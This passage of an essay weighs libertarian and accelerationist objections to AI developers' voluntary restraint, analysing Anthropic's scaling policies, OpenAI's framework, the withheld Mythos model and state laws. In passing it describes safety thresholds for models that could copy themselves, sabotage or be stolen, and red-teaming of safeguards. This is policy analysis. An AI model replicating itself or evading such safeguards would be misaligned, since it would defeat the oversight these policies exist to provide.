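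These arguments give no reason to condemn a developer that limits itself. A cautious developer is one more variation subject to market selection. Rivals will take its customers if its caution is wasteful, and may copy the caution if customers value it. A law forbidding delays like Anthropic's would reduce variety, as would a law requiring them. Andreessen also says he believes in "the people with actual information making decisions", and nobody has more information about an unreleased model than the company making it. Verdon and Bayeslord are excited by network states, which they imagine as an archipelago of communities with different systems of government competing for members and capital. A community that kept strict limits on AI would presumably be free to compete too.

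This is an objection to uniformity, which people can produce without force, so it differs slightly from the objection to coercion. If the leading developers all freely agreed to the same pause, a strict libertarian would have to allow it, but the variety would be gone. Andreessen lists cartels among his enemies, along with statism and central planning. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore welcome one developer's restraint but oppose the same restraint when every developer adopts it.

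Fitness in the theorem's example is only growth, and a company can grow quickly by selling something harmful. Selection also needs survivors, so a market can't keep the best of ten attempts and drop the rest if one of them kills everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.6 per cent. Making one of them perfectly safe would only lower it to about 8.6 per cent. Verdon and Bayeslord would probably deny that the risk is anything like that high, but the argument from variety depends on the risk being much lower and provides no evidence that it is.

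### From physics to duty

The argument that does condemn voluntary restraint is based on what Verdon and Bayeslord call the "will of the universe", a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilizations. Effective accelerationism aims to follow this bias, and one of its goals is to help the adaptive process go faster "rather than attempt to decelerate it". Under this argument, a company that chooses to delay a model goes against the bias just as a regulator does, even though the company decided freely.

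A reader who commented on the notes offered a good test of this. The reader imagines that your mother has cancer and her doctor says he could treat her, but that doing so would be wrong because the universe wills that she die and that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization. The reader asks whether you would find him persuasive.

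Physics doesn't give us a reason to help one natural process over another. Verdon and Bayeslord could answer that the doctor is wrong about which way the universe is biased, because the bias they describe is towards more intelligence, which produces medicine, and not towards decay. But decay is as natural as medicine and obeys the same physics.

Verdon and Bayeslord's notes appear to give a reason to value what the universe favours, but only by changing the wording. They begin with the claim that the universe favours matter that captures free energy and converts it to entropy. In the later discussion of the will of the universe, civilizations convert free energy to "utility" instead. Utility sounds more worth having than entropy, which a forest fire produces in abundance without giving us a reason to start more fires. Yet the notes first use "utility" to mean usefulness for acquiring resources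 so that life can reproduce and maintain itself. A tumour also acquires resources to grow and sustain itself, so utility in this sense isn't always worth having.

The universe is also a poor guide for someone who has to decide now. Verdon and Bayeslord count states among the meta-organisms, so a government that regulates AI, the company it regulates and that company's safety team have all come out of the same adaptive process. If cautious developers outcompete reckless ones, then the universe will have favoured caution, but nobody can know this until the competition is over.

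Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has challenged the accelerationist description of technological progress as well as the duty to speed it up. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that new technology often does fix the problems that older technology caused, but only through deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because countries signed agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became much better because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. Buterin credits the people who chose a direction, not an "inexorable" techno-capital machine. The solutions were still technologies, as an accelerationist might point out, but people decided that they wanted those technologies more than others, and in the case of ozone they also agreed to stop making certain chemicals.

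Verdon and Bayeslord are more convincing where they state a goal openly, as when they discuss what follows "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone can hold that value without relying on thermodynamics. It gives a reason to want advanced AI, but also to accept a delay that makes intelligence more likely to last, since a year is very little compared with the billions of years it might survive. Rao has since made an accelerationist case for slowing down.

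How much this concedes depends on whose intelligence has to survive. Verdon and Bayeslord say that their movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move into other materials to reach the stars. They see no need to worry about highly intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because they think conscious ones would outcompete them. If they are right, a future in which machines replaced humans would still meet the goal, and much of the safety case for delay would lose its force. But they offer no evidence that competition favours consciousness. They also point out that humans would never have appeared if every species in our ancestry had feared the ones that branched off from it. The point is fair, but most of those ancestral species no longer exist, so people alive now may not find it reassuring.

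### Andreessen's manifesto and its enemies

Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He holds that everything good comes from growth, which has three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology. Developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only source that can last. He calls AI a "universal problem solver", so he thinks slowing it slows progress on nearly everything else. He is much keener on humans than Verdon and Bayeslord are. He says the techno-capital machine works for us, and he wants the world to have 50 billion people or more.

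Much of the manifesto is about markets, and a libertarian could agree with that part. Andreessen repeats the economist David Friedman's remark that people do things for others out of love, for money or because of force, and he recommends money. But he also lists twelve names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology and against life, including "existential risk", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

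Companies mostly practise these last three by choice. Trust and safety is the work of keeping fraud, threats and abuse off a platform. Some laws now require parts of it, but companies also do it because users and advertisers leave a platform full of scams. Risk management is what any bank or airline does to avoid ruin, and a safety framework is more or less risk management for AI models. If these practices are the enemy, then Andreessen objects to much that companies do voluntarily, as well as to government regulation.

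Andreessen may not mean it so broadly. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he plans to defeat the ideas by explaining why they are wrong. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) observed that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta, where he sits on the board, has a large trust-and-safety workforce. The column took the quotation marks around the terms as a sign that he doesn't object to the concepts. If so, he objects to what people do in their name. However, a few paragraphs later he also names deceleration as an enemy, without quotation marks.

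Andreessen's best reason for objecting to a company's voluntary restraint is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value. If a company shelves a model that would have been worth $100 billion, it gives up $2 billion and the public loses $98 billion. Competition would then penalise needless caution far too lightly, so Andreessen has grounds to criticise a cautious company even if he trusts markets in general. A company that causes a disaster may likewise bear only a small part of the harm. However large the public's loss from a shelved model, the company has wronged the public only if it owed them the model.

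### The charge of murder

Andreessen seems to think that people are owed AI that could save their lives. He calls deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a form of murder, but he doesn't say who stopped the AI from being built. Someone such as a regulator might have stopped a willing developer by force, or the developer might have declined to build the model.

Andreessen's word "prevented" suggests force, as does his statement in the preceding paragraph that AI can save lives "if we let it". His favourite precedent is nuclear power, where he says bad ideas "effectively outlawed" fission. But the phrase "any deceleration" suggests that the murder charge doesn't require force. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) took the charge to apply to "any pause on AI development", which would include a pause that a company chose for itself.

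Suppose a nearly finished model would help hospitals catch fatal infections early, but it arrives six weeks late. Someone calculates that 5,000 people died who would have lived if it had arrived on time. Assume the figure is right and no rival's model could have saved them. (In practice this is a large assumption. If a rival's model had saved 4,000 of them, the delay would have led to 1,000 deaths.) The delay could have happened in three ways. A regulator ordered the developer to wait, the developer chose to wait so that it could secure the model's weights, or an investor who could have paid for the computing power to finish on time put the money into a video game.

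| Cause of the delay | Lives lost | If murder requires forcible prevention | If declining to build is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders the developer to wait | 5,000 | Perhaps murder | Murder |
| The developer chooses to wait | 5,000 | Not murder | Murder |
| The investor funds a game instead | 5,000 | Not murder | Murder |

Forcibly preventing a rescue is close to killing. If you hold back a lifeguard who is swimming out to a drowning man, you do more than fail to save him. The regulator likewise stands between a developer who wants to supply the model and hospitals that want to use it. But murder normally requires an intention to kill, which the regulator lacks. The regulator may also have a reason that you lack in the lifeguard case, such as evidence that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It isn't obviously wrong to hold back a rescue boat that might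 run over other swimmers. So "murder" is too strong even for forcible prevention, though the choice of word is understandable.

Failing to save someone can also be very wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by could pull out and only get his clothes muddy. Nearly everyone thinks he ought to do it. But if he walks on, we say that he let the child drown, and we reserve the word "killer" for someone who pushed the child in.

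We need to distinguish killing people from failing to save them, because everyone fails to save people nearly all the time. The investor's decision had the same result as the developer's, and his excuse is worse, since the developer was at least trying to protect people. An engineer who retires early, or a gifted student who chooses the cello over computer science, may also slow AI a little. If declining to build is murder, they are all guilty of it. Venture capitalists should be especially wary of this conclusion, because they turn down most of the companies that ask them for money.

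Libertarian ethics avoids this because it recognises no duty to produce. Nozick's basic rights are only negative, so the 5,000 patients have no claim to the developer's work or the investor's money. Even a hospital with a contract for the model could complain only of breach of contract.

Almost everyone, including Nozick, thinks the state may use force to prevent murder. If declining to build AI were literally murder, the state could therefore order a company to train a model and order its engineers to turn up for work. Andreessen names central planning as an enemy and prefers money to force, so he can't want this. Either he means only people who block AI by force, or he doesn't mean "murder" in the sense that would justify using force to stop it.

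### What can be said for the charge

The kindest reading is that Andreessen was writing a manifesto and exaggerated when he wrote "a form of murder". Elsewhere he calls advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do", which is how people usually describe something admirable but optional. On this reading, he wants readers to notice deaths they would otherwise ignore.

He has a point, and Buterin largely agrees. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin complains that the American drug regulator is far too ready to delay or block new drugs. He says bioethics too often treats 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from delayed treatments as a statistic. He also reproduces a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which both world wars are visible but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. Anyone who wants to delay AI, including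 a company that delays by choice, should count the people who die waiting.

Andreessen could also defend a more modest duty that applies to some developers but not to the investor. The passer-by at the pond has to act because the rescue is easy, nearly certain to work and requires almost no sacrifice. A company is in a similar position if it has a finished medical model that it knows is safe and could release cheaply. The investor isn't, because he has a hundred proposals and can't tell which will save anybody. This principle is sensible, and it would make some voluntary restraint wrong. But it wouldn't condemn Anthropic's delay, which held up pretraining, when there was no finished model to release, and was partly meant to make the model safer.

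When the manifesto came out, Fortune objected by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives that AI might end. The first objection is weaker than it looks. Hospitals and laboratories can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so delaying such a model also delays its medical uses, even if the people who asked for the delay didn't intend that. The second objection is more serious, because the manifesto contains no estimate of lives lost to AI to set against the lives saved, and without one every delay looks like a loss.

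### Buterin's selective acceleration

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants to accelerate technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) observed that the position combines ideas that people often think are in tension, and that it isn't solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

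Buterin grants that pessimists about earlier technologies were wrong on balance. He thinks AI is different because it is a new type of mind that could overtake ours, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5 to 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. He therefore asks developers to be "much more selective and intentional" about what they build. He wants tools that extend what people can do, and fewer systems that act on their own. A developer who took this advice would leave some profitable things unbuilt without any law requiring it. Buterin still considers himself a kind of accelerationist.

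Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, is as suspicious of central control as Verdon is, but he draws a different conclusion from it. He ran polls on social media asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI controlled by a single group or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The people who answer his polls are not a fair sample of the public, but they include many who distrust concentrated power, so the result suggests that such distrust can make people want restraint.

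Buterin also tells libertarians that his view is a more pragmatic version of theirs, and that he would accept government intervention now, at least if cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. A libertarian who treats rights as side constraints would reject intervention on those grounds.

Some people in AI safety replied that Buterin's plan to build defences was too slow. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't time to build them all, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he received. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he admitted that he had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence.

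The rules he then proposed go well beyond voluntary restraint. He would start with legal liability, mainly for users, because they decide what an AI does. Users can't always pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, and the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and takes over. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to make industrial AI hardware that stops working unless it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the machines or for none, so nobody could secretly keep chosen machines running while the rest stopped.

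This would compel restraint on a huge scale. Buterin tries to make it tolerable by exempting consumer devices and keeping the power in reserve until there are clear warning signs. He remains sceptical of slowing technology in general, partly because whoever cheats will get ahead, and he thinks such strategies can work only for a while.

According to Coinlive, Buterin gave rough figures in a 2026 debate with Verdon, saying that reaching human-level AI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, and that a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. He wasn't sure that humanity could choose the slower path. If we generously assume that safe superintelligence would end all deaths, a four-year delay would let about 240 million people die, so by Andreessen's most literal standard Buterin is defending murder on an enormous scale. By Carlsmith's method, the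 delay would be worth it to people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 3 percentage points. If the starting risk is 5 to 10 per cent, the delay would have to remove between 30 and 60 per cent of it, which is a lot to expect from four years but not absurd. A 400-year delay could never pass the same test, since everyone now alive would be dead before it ended.

Verdon has not softened his general position, judging by how the organisers of that debate presented it. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes effective accelerationism as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. It mentions no exception for limits that a developer sets for itself, though a one-line summary might well leave one out. Andreessen's firm, a16z, promoted the debate again in April 2026 under the title *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

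Andreessen has kept returning to the same themes. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a podcast his firm posted in August 2025, he discussed the thermodynamic roots of effective accelerationism and compared worries about AI with the old debates over nuclear power. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted his conversation with Horowitz about the manifesto, first broadcast in 2023, with a link to the full text. This suggests he still stands by the manifesto. But the repost came months before Anthropic's delay and the autumn's proposals to slow frontier development, so it is only indirect evidence of what he would say about a company that decides to wait.

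## Limits a developer sets for itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out when the company would hold itself back, took effect on 19 September 2023, more than three years before Anthropic delayed its next model. The policy drew on a framework being developed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The British government had been urging developers to write such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this but described the company's own policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting". Because Anthropic was free to have no policy at all, its decision is a good case for telling the libertarian and accelerationist objections apart.

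### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was level 1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was level 2, because it had some dangerous knowledge but not enough to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

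Each level required safeguards. At level 3, the company had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and failed to get seriously harmful help from it.

A model can gain abilities between tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress by effective compute, roughly the computing power that would produce the same performance if training methods had not improved. It would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. If the danger starts at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that passes at 99 would be tested again at 396, and that test should trigger well before the model reaches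 600.

If a test was triggered, the company would follow these steps:

1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they weren't, it would pause training and study the model.
3. If the test turned out to be too cautious, it would write a better one and update the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
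5. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic might loosen its limits substantially after consulting governments.

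Anthropic judged its own compliance. Its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the company had not designed its tests to give the sixfold margin. The company decided that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six and stopped specifying the margin. Its stated reasons were sensible enough, but a company bound by statute could not have changed the rules by itself.

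Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had more specific thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This is very close to the precautionary principle that Thierer criticises, but he objects to officials imposing it on inventors, whereas Anthropic adopted it for itself.

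### What Anthropic dropped in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to meet a fixed standard of safety or stop. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have paused the training of a sufficiently capable model until level 3 security was in place. If it could not make a finished model safe even with interim measures, it would have withdrawn the model or deleted its weights. Those duties mostly did not depend on what rivals did. In version 3.0, Anthropic set out recommendations for the whole industry but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

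Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. The company had met level 3 in May 2025 at reasonable cost, partly by adding classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet, for three reasons.

First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might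 be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says it is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include running ambitious security research projects, keeping records of all its critical development work and having AI search those records for signs of trouble. These measures are useful, but a company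 could complete all of them and still have a model that a state could steal.

The new policy also relies more on public disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals pose much of the risk anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

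Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made clear that the company remained free to pause at other times. Version 3.4 (2026) went a little further, saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

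A promise to consider pausing is weaker than the 2023 wording because it gives the company a way out when it would rather not pause, which is when a promise matters most. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, nevertheless concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments nobody would keep. It also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

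### When a rival takes the risk first

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI will then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

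OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also summarises the framework's adjustment clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the main targets of criticism when the framework came out.

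Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to version 2.2, so both companies had qualified their promises before 2026.

| Policy | When a rival's conduct can lower the developer's limits |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | After a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | When a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world |
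| Anthropic, February 2026 | No particular act is necessary, because the company no longer promises to meet the full standard alone |

OpenAI's conditions are more demanding than they look. If two companies each promise to stay safer than the other, neither can undercut the other, so only a company without such a promise can bring safety standards very low. The check on overall risk is the weak point, and OpenAI does that checking itself. If ten developers each made an adjustment that added half a percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would have added about five points.

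### Applying the two objections

The anti-coercion objection doesn't apply to any of these policies. Anthropic adopted its limits voluntarily in 2023, and nobody has a right to force it to keep them. Anthropic also said that year that its contracts with firms that distribute its models must bind them to the same or similar safety measures. A strict libertarian like Rothbard would not object to this, because the distributor can refuse the contract.

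The anti-restraint objection is to the threshold itself. A threshold with a pause attached requires a company to stop when its model becomes unusually capable, which is when an accelerationist most wants it to continue. If "any deceleration" leads to deaths, as Andreessen wrote, then the 2023 promise was to let people die under certain conditions. Anthropic would answer that it wants to make powerful models usable, not to prohibit them. Its 2023 policy provided for vetted researchers to have access to potentially dangerous biological abilities if they needed them for work such as cancer research. That would reduce the harm from the limit but not remove it, since other people would still have to wait.

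Safeguards that don't cause a delay are harder to categorize. The public loses nothing when a classifier stops a would-be poisoner, but it loses something valuable when the classifier also blocks a vaccine researcher's questions. Someone who holds the anti-restraint objection should want fewer false alarms, but need not object to the classifier itself.

When Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, it gave neither the libertarian nor the accelerationist objection as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This is a prudential objection to pausing alone.

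Suppose that Anthropic's work has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that each of four rivals has a 3 per cent chance, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 12.4 per cent. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 11.5 per cent. Because rivals carry most of the risk, a pause can be expected to help only a little, but their share of the risk is no reason to expect a pause to do harm.

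Anthropic's argument that a pause would do harm depends on its other claim, that rivals would become more dangerous without it. If its absence raised each rival's risk from 3 to 3.5 per cent, the total risk would be about 13.3 per cent, which is higher than if it had not paused. The break-even point is a little over 3.2 per cent per rival, so the dispute in this example is about whether Anthropic's presence lowers each rival's risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

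Anthropic has some evidence of such influence. Within a few months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies have since added classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, which counts against the case for staying ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing that the world is safer if it carries on. None of this proves the argument wrong, but other people have good reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check its numbers.

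An accelerationist might welcome the revision because it makes pauses less likely, but couldn't accept the reasoning behind it. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is far enough ahead, or if all its highly capable competitors are safer than it is. Someone who thinks slowing down is wrong in itself would object most to a slowdown that the whole industry joins, because no rival would be left to provide what the others hold back.

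### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

No capability threshold in version 3 required this, because the thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not hacking. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity. In 2025, Anthropic had listed hacking as an ability to keep under review and said it would consider limited access or a phased release for models that were very good at it. It had not promised to do either, so Mythos is an even clearer example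 of voluntary restraint than a pause under the 2023 policy would have been.

A company might exaggerate a danger to make its product sound impressive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence for this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The result is mixed for Anthropic. It supports giving defenders a head start, because a known flaw becomes more dangerous when a model can exploit it, but it gives less support to the idea that the model would uncover many new ones.

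Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, which version 2.2 had listed as an interim measure. Most users therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, and the one they got had limits on a few kinds of request.

The anti-coercion objection again does not apply here, since Anthropic owned the model and could choose its customers. Under the anti-restraint objection, two months of withheld use is a loss, and everyone who might have benefited in that time has a grievance. But the restriction also gave the early users time to repair their software. Buterin, who advocates defensive technology, has reason to approve of it. For an accelerationist who judges by outcomes, the case depends on how much damage the repairs prevented, and nobody seems to have a good figure for that.

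### Wrong, folly or pretext

Critics of AI safety policy often object to something broader than a scaling policy, so sorting them takes some inference. The table takes what six critics or pairs of critics have written and applies it to a developer's voluntary limits.

| Critic | Relevant remark | Likely complaint about a voluntary limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Recommends voluntary self-regulation | None in principle |
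| Akintola | AI companies could slow down by themselves | None about restraint, some suspicion of motives |
| Andreessen | Any deceleration of AI will cost lives | Wrong |
| Verdon and Bayeslord | People should help the adaptive process to accelerate | Wrong, on their argument from the will of the universe |
| Catalini | China would not wait for American labs | Folly |
| Trent | The call to slow the frontier works like a moat | Pretext |

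Andreessen's entry is the least certain of the six. He published his manifesto within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, but he may not have meant his attack on risk management to apply to a company's own tests. The entry for Verdon and Bayeslord leaves out their argument for variety, under which one cautious developer would be acceptable. None of the remarks in the table is about the Mythos restriction, so these critics' views on that decision are too uncertain to classify.

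Catalini's question is very close to Anthropic's reason for revising its policy, which is that a developer achieves little by stopping while a rival carries on. Anthropic now largely accepts this objection to unilateral restraint. Anthropic and Catalini disagree about the remedy, since Anthropic wants governments to bind every developer and Catalini was replying to people who wanted that kind of government help.

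Anthropic's own account also gives some support to the suspicion that its policy was a pretext. The company wrote in 2026 that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". A critic who thought in 2023 that the voluntary policy would end in legislation was therefore right. This doesn't show that the purpose was to shut out rivals. Version 3 of the policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is an odd request from a company trying to exclude them. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic gives up nothing by saying this, and that what matters is who can afford to comply with the resulting laws.

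### Pressure from everyone but the state

Outside pressure usually helps shape the limits a company sets for itself. Amodei asks recruits to pass messages on to rival companies as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which customers and sometimes the media also reward responsible practices. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many people acting separately produce the effect and hardly anyone notices it. He says it works better for the leading company, though others can use it too.

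Pressure from employees and customers does not make a developer's limits compelled, by the definition of voluntary restraint. An engineer who will join only a company with a good safety policy is making an offer, while one who says she will resign unless the policy improves is making something closer to a threat, at least compared with what would normally happen. But she has every right to leave, so on a moral baseline she deprives the company of nothing it is owed. The same is true of a customer who goes elsewhere. Libertarians need to distinguish refusing to deal from compulsion, because a market in which nobody could refuse would not be free.

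Accelerationists who trust markets are in a more awkward position when customers and engineers want caution. Andreessen could say the buyers are mistaken, but he would then be arguing, as regulators do, that the market has got something wrong.

Anthropic has also given its staff ways to hold it to its policy. Under version 3.4, it shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These arrangements make it harder for the company to break the policy quietly, but they do less to prevent it from changing the policy openly, as it did in February 2026. The board must approve changes, and it has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not have to follow the Trust's advice.

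Investors could push for speed or for caution, because a delay reduces their revenue but a disaster could destroy the company. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and shareholders in a listed company may be less patient about that. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said in November that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy as it prepared to list its shares. At the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, was condemning the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the company had paused the general release of new advanced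 models. It is unclear from the order of events whether investors, campaigners or the company's own tests contributed most to the pause.

It is harder to tell whether a developer's limits are voluntary when officials have asked for them, because a government can follow a request with a law. Anthropic's first policy overlapped with voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. By 2025, Anthropic was also citing commitments from an international summit in Seoul. If companies signed to avoid something worse, their restraint was less voluntary than it looked.

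By 2026, the US government cared more about competitiveness than about safety, and Anthropic loosened its policy, citing the political climate as one reason. This fits the idea that fear of regulation had kept the limits in place. It also fits Anthropic's own explanation, that it had counted on governments to bind its rivals and they hadn't. The Mythos restriction favours Anthropic's explanation, because less than two months after the revision, the company held back a valuable model when it had little reason to fear a federal safety law. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so having one was no longer entirely the company's choice.

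## Laws that make voluntary frameworks binding

California has tried twice to turn safety frameworks into law, both times through bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. He called the first, SB 1047, a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group on how to regulate frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2025, he signed Wiener's milder second bill, SB 53.

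New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the bill's whole text with California's or veto it. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text and kept several of his own provisions. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

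### What each law requires

Both states define the most advanced models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. They differ much more in what they require of companies with such models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training began, to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

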